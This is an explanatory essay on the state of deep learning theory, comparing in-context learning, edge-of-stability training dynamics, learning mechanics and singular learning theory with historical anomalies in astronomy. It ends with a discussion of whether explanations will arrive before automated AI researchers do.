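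Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested a Bayesian model on Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B. They used five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, with each set about one outlook, such as the belief that life has no meaning. The prompts contained up to 128 questions, answered as a person with that outlook would answer them. The researchers measured how likely Llama was to answer the next question in the same way. They also used activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the network's activations to make a behaviour more or less likely.

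In their model, steering changes the initial odds of a concept and examples add evidence for it. The two effects add up on a logarithmic scale, roughly as

log odds = b + am + cN^(1−α)

where m is the strength of the steering, N is the number of examples, and a, b, c and α are constants that the researchers fit to the data. This gives an S-shaped curve, with little change at first and then a rapid switch, as in the table of odds for the nationality prompt. Steering moves the switch earlier or later. The correlation between the model's predictions and Llama's behaviour, at steering strengths that the researchers had left out when fitting the constants, averaged 0.98.

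This is good evidence that examples work much like accumulating evidence in a large language model. The prediction that steering and examples would add up in this way was also new, so the Bayesian account is progressive by Lakatos's standard. But the exponent departs from the simplest form of the theory, in which independent examples each add the same amount to the log odds and α is zero. If α were 0.5, four times as many examples would provide only twice as much evidence. Bigelow and colleagues also chose tasks that they expected the model to master within 128 examples. Their equation predicts how quickly Llama will switch to a behaviour it can already produce, but not which behaviours it can produce.

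### An anomaly that existing theory permits

As far as researchers have explained in-context learning, they have done so within existing theory. Their explanations use least squares, which Adrien-Marie Legendre published in 1805, and Bayes' rule, which is older. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) proves that under narrow assumptions, including a linear final step and fixed features, this kind of adaptation to context is equivalent to kernel ridge regression, a standard statistical method. Researchers had to give up the assumption that a model can learn a task only by changing its parameters, but they did not have to change any theorem.

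Much of in-context learning remains unexplained. No theory can predict from a collection of text and a network's design which tasks the trained model will be able to learn from examples, whereas Laplace's correction gave a number for the speed of sound and Clairaut's gave one for the Moon's apogee. Lavie and colleagues write that the ability to predict such capabilities "lags far behind" the understanding of how loss falls as models grow. With 100 examples, GPT-3 removed inserted symbols from two-thirds of words but reversed fewer than one word in 200, and none of the three accounts would have predicted that difference.

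Wilson denies that overfitting in deep learning is mysterious, but he includes in-context learning among the features that set neural networks apart. He grants that some older methods come close, such as Gaussian processes, which can make predictions from new data without changing their settings. Still, he calls the range of problems on which transformers can do this "unprecedented", and gives the example of language models that forecast time series about as well as models built for that purpose. He compares a transformer to a large mixture of Gaussian processes from which the prompt selects a suitable combination. The comparison resembles Xie's account and also leaves unexplained what training puts into the mixture.

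In-context learning is therefore closest to Laudan's non-refuting anomalies, such as the planets' shared direction around the Sun. Astronomers later explained that direction by the solar system's formation from a rotating disc of gas and dust, without changing the laws of motion. The structure of language models' training text may likewise explain what they can learn in context, or the explanation may require concepts that nobody has yet. Xie and colleagues published their account 18 months after Brown and colleagues described GPT-3 in May 2020, but researchers had still not agreed on a complete explanation by October 2026.

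## Whether deep learning has a theory for its puzzles to contradict

Newton's theory predicted an exact path for Mercury, so Le Verrier could calculate how far the planet strayed from it. None of the three deep learning puzzles began with a predicted number that turned out wrong. Statistical learning theory's limits on error were too loose to conflict with any result, and nobody had calculated when a network should grok or what it should be able to learn from a prompt.

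*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes deep learning theory as "a family of partially overlapping explanatory programs". Each program makes its own assumptions and leaves something out. A theorem about the lazy regime, for instance, may show why a very wide network can fit its data, but it cannot explain how a network learns new features. Researchers share methods and standard problems, as in one of Kuhn's paradigms, but they have no theory that they all expect to give the right answer.

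In another respect, deep learning researchers know more than astronomers did. Physicists had to infer the law of gravity from observations, whereas engineers write the equations of training themselves. Simon and colleagues list the ingredients of training as the network's design, its data, the loss and the rule that updates the parameters. Researchers can inspect all of these and record every weight at every step. The explanation of grokking will therefore not be that the computer used some update rule other than θ − η∇L(θ).

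A new framework for deep learning would therefore have to consist of new concepts, like those physicists use for gases. In principle, ordinary mechanics describes every molecule in a balloon. But no single molecule has a temperature, and the simple relation between the balloon's pressure, volume and temperature appears only when physicists average over the molecules. In deep learning, the training data are the one ingredient without a known equation, since people wrote the text and took the photographs, so some of the missing concepts may be about language and images more than about networks.

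### The edge of stability

One puzzle about gradient descent has already led to a new concept of this sort. Suppose the loss is a bowl-shaped function of a single parameter x, L = ½kx², where k is the curvature. The gradient is kx, so each step with step size η replaces x with (1 − ηk)x. If k is greater than 2/η, then 1 − ηk is below −1, and each step overshoots the bottom and lands higher on the other side. With a curvature of 20, ten steps with a step size of 0.09 shrink x to about a tenth of its original size, because each step multiplies it by −0.8, while ten steps with a step size of 0.11 multiply x by −1.2 each time and grow it to about six times its original size.

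A network has many parameters, and its loss curves more in some directions than in others. Its sharpness, S, is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. (Mathematically, S is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the table of the loss's second derivatives.) A standard theorem, the descent lemma, guarantees that if S never exceeds some value ℓ, each step lowers the loss by at least

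η(1 − ηℓ/2)‖∇L‖²

This is positive only if ℓ is below 2/η. Many analyses of training therefore assumed that the sharpness stays below that limit.

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, trained networks with full-batch gradient descent, in which every step uses all the training examples. The sharpness rose during training until it reached 2/η, a tendency they called progressive sharpening. The parameters then began to swing back and forth, farther each time, and the loss jumped, as the bowl model predicts. But training did not break down. The sharpness stayed at or slightly above 2/η, and the loss kept falling in the long run, with many short rises. They called this regime the edge of stability and found it in eleven kinds of network trained on images and in a transformer trained on text.

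They also showed that the step size sets the limit. In one run, they trained with a limit of 200, then cut the step size so that the limit became 300. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped rising at the new limit.

Training would be very slow if it avoided the edge. When the group trained an image network called VGG with extremely small steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Keeping the limit above that peak would require a step size below 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With a step size of 0.16, which puts the limit at 12.5, the same network finished training in 329 steps.

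The descent lemma is still true, but its condition fails in practice. The findings did contradict some common advice, such as the rule that the best step size is 1 divided by the current sharpness. When Cohen's group tried this rule, a fixed step size chosen at the start of training worked much better. Wu and colleagues had recorded the phenomenon before anyone recognized it, as astronomers had with Uranus. In 2018 they published a table in which the final sharpness of several networks was close to 2/η.

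### How the swings limit themselves

Eighteen months later, Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explained why training does not break down. Imagine the parameters moving along a valley while bouncing between its walls. If x is the distance from the valley floor, the loss is roughly

L = L(floor) + ½Sx²

Gradient descent can reduce this loss by moving towards the floor or by moving along the valley to where S is smaller. The push along the valley is proportional to x², so it is strong only when the swings are large. The bowl model leaves out this push because it treats the curvature as constant.

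Training then goes through a cycle:

1. While the swings are small, ordinary descent raises the sharpness.
2. When the sharpness passes 2/η, the swings grow.
3. Large swings push the parameters towards a flatter part of the valley.
4. The sharpness falls below 2/η, the swings shrink, and the cycle begins again.

Write y for the difference between the sharpness and 2/η. In the simplest version of the theory, each step makes these replacements:

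x → −(1 + ηy)x

y → y + η(α − βx²/2)

Here α is the rate at which ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and β measures how strongly the sharpness varies from place to place. Suppose α is 1 and β is 8. The bracket in the second line is 0.84 for a swing of 0.2, so the sharpness rises. It is −3 for a swing of 1, so the sharpness falls quickly. The two effects balance at a swing of 0.5. Damian and colleagues note that a smoothed version of these equations has the same form as a classic model of predator and prey populations, in which each population limits the other.

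The theory predicts the loss and the sharpness throughout training, and experiments on standard networks agreed with it. But it assumes progressive sharpening (a positive α) without explaining it, and its proofs cover only cases with one unstable direction.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, simplified the description by averaging over the swings. Swings to the left and right cancel, but their squares do not. With one unstable direction, the averaged parameters w follow a smooth path, the central flow:

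dw/dt = −∇L(w) − ½σ²∇S(w)

where σ² is the average of x². At the edge of stability, σ² must be just large enough to stop the sharpness from rising, which makes it 2α/β. In the example above σ² is 0.25, so the typical swing is again 0.5. The formula contains nothing for a researcher to adjust.

This also explains how a network can improve while its measured loss goes up. The measured loss is the loss along the smooth path plus about σ²/η from the swings. The first part falls steadily, and the second part accounts for the rises. The 2024 paper extends the method to RMSProp, which adapts the size of its steps during training. The paper's equations accurately predicted long training runs of realistic networks. However, the derivations are informal and cover only full-batch training. Engineers normally use a small random batch of examples for each step, and the sharpness then doesn't settle at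 a value predictable from the settings.

Nobody has explained why sharpness rises in ordinary networks, but Simon and colleagues cite proofs for networks without nonlinear steps. Work on the subject continues, for example in *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026).

Like Clairaut, the researchers kept the existing equations and calculated a term that others had left out. But they also introduced a quantity, σ², that does not appear in the training rule, and the simple law for the averaged path cannot be written without it. Whether that counts as a new framework depends, as it did for beta decay, on which theory is meant. These explanations leave the training rule unchanged but require giving up the habit of treating the loss as a fixed bowl.

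### The case for a learning mechanics

Jeremy Cohen, who helped to lead the 2021 and 2024 papers on the edge of stability, is one of Simon's thirteen co-authors. The group thinks that results of this kind are the beginnings of a general theory, which they call learning mechanics. It would describe how training proceeds, use averages over many weights and examples, and predict typical results instead of setting limits on the worst ones. They offer five lines of evidence:

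| Evidence | Example | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified networks that researchers can solve exactly | Networks without nonlinear steps learn the strongest patterns in their data first | A general solvable model of nonlinear networks |
| Limits of infinite size | An infinitely wide network keeps its initial features or learns new ones, depending on how its output scales with width | Proof that real networks approximate infinite ones |
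| Simple empirical laws | Loss falls as a power of the computation, data and number of parameters used | A way to calculate the powers in advance |
| Training settings that researchers can study separately | A learning rate chosen for a small network also suits a larger one | A full explanation of why this works at ordinary sizes |
| Behaviour that different systems share | Image generators with different designs turn the same random noise into nearly the same picture | An agreed way to measure how similar two networks are |

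The fourth line has the most direct practical use. Greg Yang and colleagues studied how training changes as a network gets wider and wrote the learning rate as η₀ × widthᶜ. If c is −1, for example, doubling the width halves the learning rate. Their theory gives the values of c that keep a network learning new features at any width, so engineers can find a good η₀ on a small network and use it for a large one. Experiments with transformers confirmed that the best η₀ hardly changed with width.

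The third line consists mostly of regularities that still need a theory. Simon and colleagues compare them with the laws of Kepler and Boyle, which people also found before they could explain them. That precedent is encouraging, though Kepler published his first two laws in 1609 and Newton didn't explain them until 1687.

Some people object that decades of work have produced no theory. Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning became successful only recently, that many more researchers now work on it, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. Others doubt that anyone can explain something as complicated as a language model from first principles. Simon and colleagues agree that this will take a long time, but they expect theories of individual parts to be useful sooner, as the theory of learning rates has been.

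Another objection is that people care about how a model behaves, which a theory of weights and gradients cannot describe. Simon's group answers that learning mechanics would be the physics of deep learning, mechanistic interpretability its biology, and the study of a model's abilities and goals its psychology. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what a network's internal parts do, as Nanda and colleagues did for modular addition. Other critics want a theory of data instead, and the group replies that the field needs both.

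The replies in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* show that a theory is possible, but the title claims that there will be one. The reply about data is the least satisfying, because if the structure of text determines which tasks a model can learn in context, a theory could explain training and still leave in-context learning almost unexplained.

### What a new theory should have to show

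*Quick Paper Review*, by the writer of *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, found the case for learning mechanics more convincing in showing that some theory exists than in showing that it is useful. The reviewer knew of one notable application, the scaling of learning rates and similar settings, and thought engineers could have worked it out by experiment or with simple models. Engineers had also told the reviewer that academic theory of this kind had not helped them with language models.

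The same author debated the value of partial theories with Dmitry Vaintrob, a researcher who commented on the essay. Vaintrob compared the field with physics before the Second World War. Someone who wanted to know the Sun's fate then would have found only an assortment of tools: an idealized law for the light of hot objects, an exact solution for hydrogen but not for most materials, and theories that worked only in certain limits. None of these explained the Sun on its own, but they led physicists to a working theory. A critic who rejected each tool for not explaining the Sun would have misunderstood how theories develop.

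The author replied that physicists already knew far more about the Sun than this suggests. By the 1920s they knew that it contained hydrogen and helium, and that four hydrogen nuclei weigh about 0.7 percent more than one helium nucleus. Arthur Eddington argued that this difference was the source of the Sun's energy. Deep learning researchers have found statistical regularities, such as the power laws for loss, but have only a rudimentary idea of how training produces capable systems. The author concluded that a theory meant to explain much of deep learning should offer "a clear novel insight", as relativity and quantum mechanics did, or produce interesting experimental results.

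Vaintrob then pointed to mean-field theory, which describes the whole population of units by its average behaviour. Earlier theories of very wide networks had expanded around a trivial starting point, where features never change, but mean-field theory has other starting points where they do. After further reading, the author accepted in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* that this line of work had made steady progress and predictions that came true in practice, but still doubted that it would explain why large networks generalize.

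Vaintrob is right that partial tools usually come before a theory, but they also accumulate in fields that make no progress toward one, so having them is weak evidence that a theory is near. The author's demand is a better test, and the work on the edge of stability passes it on a small scale. That work added an insight the older analyses lacked, that large swings reduce the curvature that causes them, and its numerical predictions agreed with experiments on real networks.

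### Puzzles as tests of broader theories

*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) argues that researchers put too much effort into explaining puzzles one at a time. It examines double descent, grokking and the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network contains a much smaller one that could learn equally well if trained alone. The papers that introduced these three ideas together had 7,272 citations by June 2025, and 149 papers at one 2024 conference mentioned at least one of the ideas.

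Yet engineers seldom meet any of the three in practice. Double descent usually disappears with ordinary precautions against overfitting and generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size. Researchers have found no practical way to identify a "lottery ticket" before training, and Jonathan Frankle, who proposed the hypothesis, no longer recommends working on it. A separate explanation for each puzzle may therefore be true but of little use. Jeffares and van der Schaar recommend using the puzzles as extreme cases that can expose errors in broader theories. They also want researchers to register predictions before running experiments and try harder to reconcile rival explanations.

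The history of astronomy supports their recommendation better than it supports their emphasis on usefulness. Mercury's extra 43 arcseconds per century made no practical difference to anyone in 1859, but they helped Einstein reject one theory of gravity and keep another, because both theories predicted a number. A puzzle can test a broad theory of deep learning only if the theory makes a definite prediction about it, and most do not yet. Explanations of single puzzles can help supply such predictions. For example, Damian and colleagues set out to explain one odd regularity, and their method now applies to several ways of training.

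The argument also covers only what Jeffares and van der Schaar call edge cases. It does not apply to in-context learning, which people use every day, or to the edge of stability, which full-batch training of standard image networks reaches at every reasonable step size.

### Singular learning theory

A more radical proposal is singular learning theory, which the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe set out in a 2009 book. It begins from the fact that many different parameter settings can make a network behave in exactly the same way. Consider two small models for a problem where the right answer is always zero:

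- The first predicts ax₁ + bx₂. With suitably scaled inputs its average squared error is a² + b², so only a = b = 0 is exactly right.
- The second predicts abx and has an error of (ab)², so it is exactly right whenever either parameter is zero.

If a and b each range from −1 to 1, the settings with an error below 0.0001 make up about 0.008 percent of all settings for the first model and 5.6 percent for the second, although both have two parameters.

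The theory describes Bayesian learning, which gives every parameter setting a probability and updates these probabilities as data arrive. With n examples, the penalty for a solution's complexity is about λ log n, where λ, the learning coefficient, measures how fast the volume of good settings shrinks as the allowed error decreases. In older statistical theory, λ is half the number of parameters, which gives 1 for the first model. For the second model, λ is only ½. A solution in a network with millions of parameters can likewise have a small λ, and a Bayesian learner will then prefer it to a more complicated solution that fits equally well. This makes precise Wilson's suggestion that simple solutions occupy larger regions.

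The evidence for the theory consists mainly of theorems about Bayesian learning and worked examples in Watanabe's books. Jesse Hoogland and colleagues have also used estimates of λ to divide the training of small transformers into stages. *The Shallow Reality of 'Deep Learning Theory'* argues that classical learning theory rests on wrong assumptions and that a useful replacement will probably build on singular learning theory. *The paper that killed deep learning theory* also credits singular learning theory with real insights, including the importance of interchangeable parameter settings, though Vaintrob replied that these insights are older and standard.

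However, engineers train networks by gradient descent, and nobody has shown that it chooses among solutions as a Bayesian learner would. In the comments on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, one defender of the theory conceded this and added that the theory shows only how very large models can generalize well and does not fully explain why they do. Another commenter objected that the theory's main formulas are most reliable when there are very many examples, whereas the puzzle concerns networks with more parameters than examples. The defender answered that physicists often use such approximations outside the range where they are proven, and that only experiments can show where they fail. The critic also doubted that current estimates of λ for real networks are accurate.

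Singular learning theory is the clearest candidate for a new framework in this debate, because it replaces the basic measure of complexity. But it is further than the central-flow equations from describing how networks are trained, because it describes a different kind of learning. The central-flow equations already describe their target training method, at least in its full-batch form.

### Whether the explanations will come in time

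Simon and colleagues give safety as one reason to want a theory. Governments will probably have to regulate powerful AI systems, and it is hard to regulate a technology that nobody can describe clearly. A theory of training could also support interpretability by showing when its assumptions hold, such as the assumption that a network represents each concept as a direction in the space of its internal numbers. But the critic in *Quick Paper Review* points out that learning mechanics does not try to identify which algorithm a particular network has learned, so it could not be used on its own to audit that network.

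If existing concepts are enough, researchers may explain the remaining puzzles within a few years, as they did with the swings at the edge of stability. If new concepts are necessary, the explanations may come after companies have built and deployed the systems that people most need to understand. OpenAI, for example, aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, a target it kept in *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September. It also announced there that, by its own measurements, it had reached its earlier goal of an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work, and Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

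OpenAI's target date, March 2028, is 17 months from October 2026. Astronomers took 25 years to explain the motion of Uranus and 56 to explain Mercury's. If explaining why large networks tend to learn simple solutions took as long, counting from the random-label experiment of 2016, researchers would have the answer in 2041 or 2072. Simon and colleagues are more optimistic and expect a theory to solve their ten main open problems "in the next decade", but that could still mean 2036, eight years after OpenAI's date.

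The time it took to resolve these older anomalies is a poor basis for forecasting how long deep learning's will take. Historians remember these cases because they were unusual, and the discrepancy in the speed of sound took longer to resolve than the anomaly in either planet's orbit, even though it needed no new mechanics. Astronomers also had to wait for planets to move, whereas researchers studying small networks can run another experiment the same afternoon. OpenAI may also miss its target.

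Automated researchers might also shorten the wait for a theory by working on it themselves. Simon and colleagues doubt that AI systems will suddenly solve the problem alone, and they expect people to remain involved. They add that people will need a theory they can understand if they want to oversee AI systems. If those systems produce the theory, someone will have to check it before using it to judge them. Checking is usually easier than discovery, but even Euler needed a month to check Clairaut's calculation.
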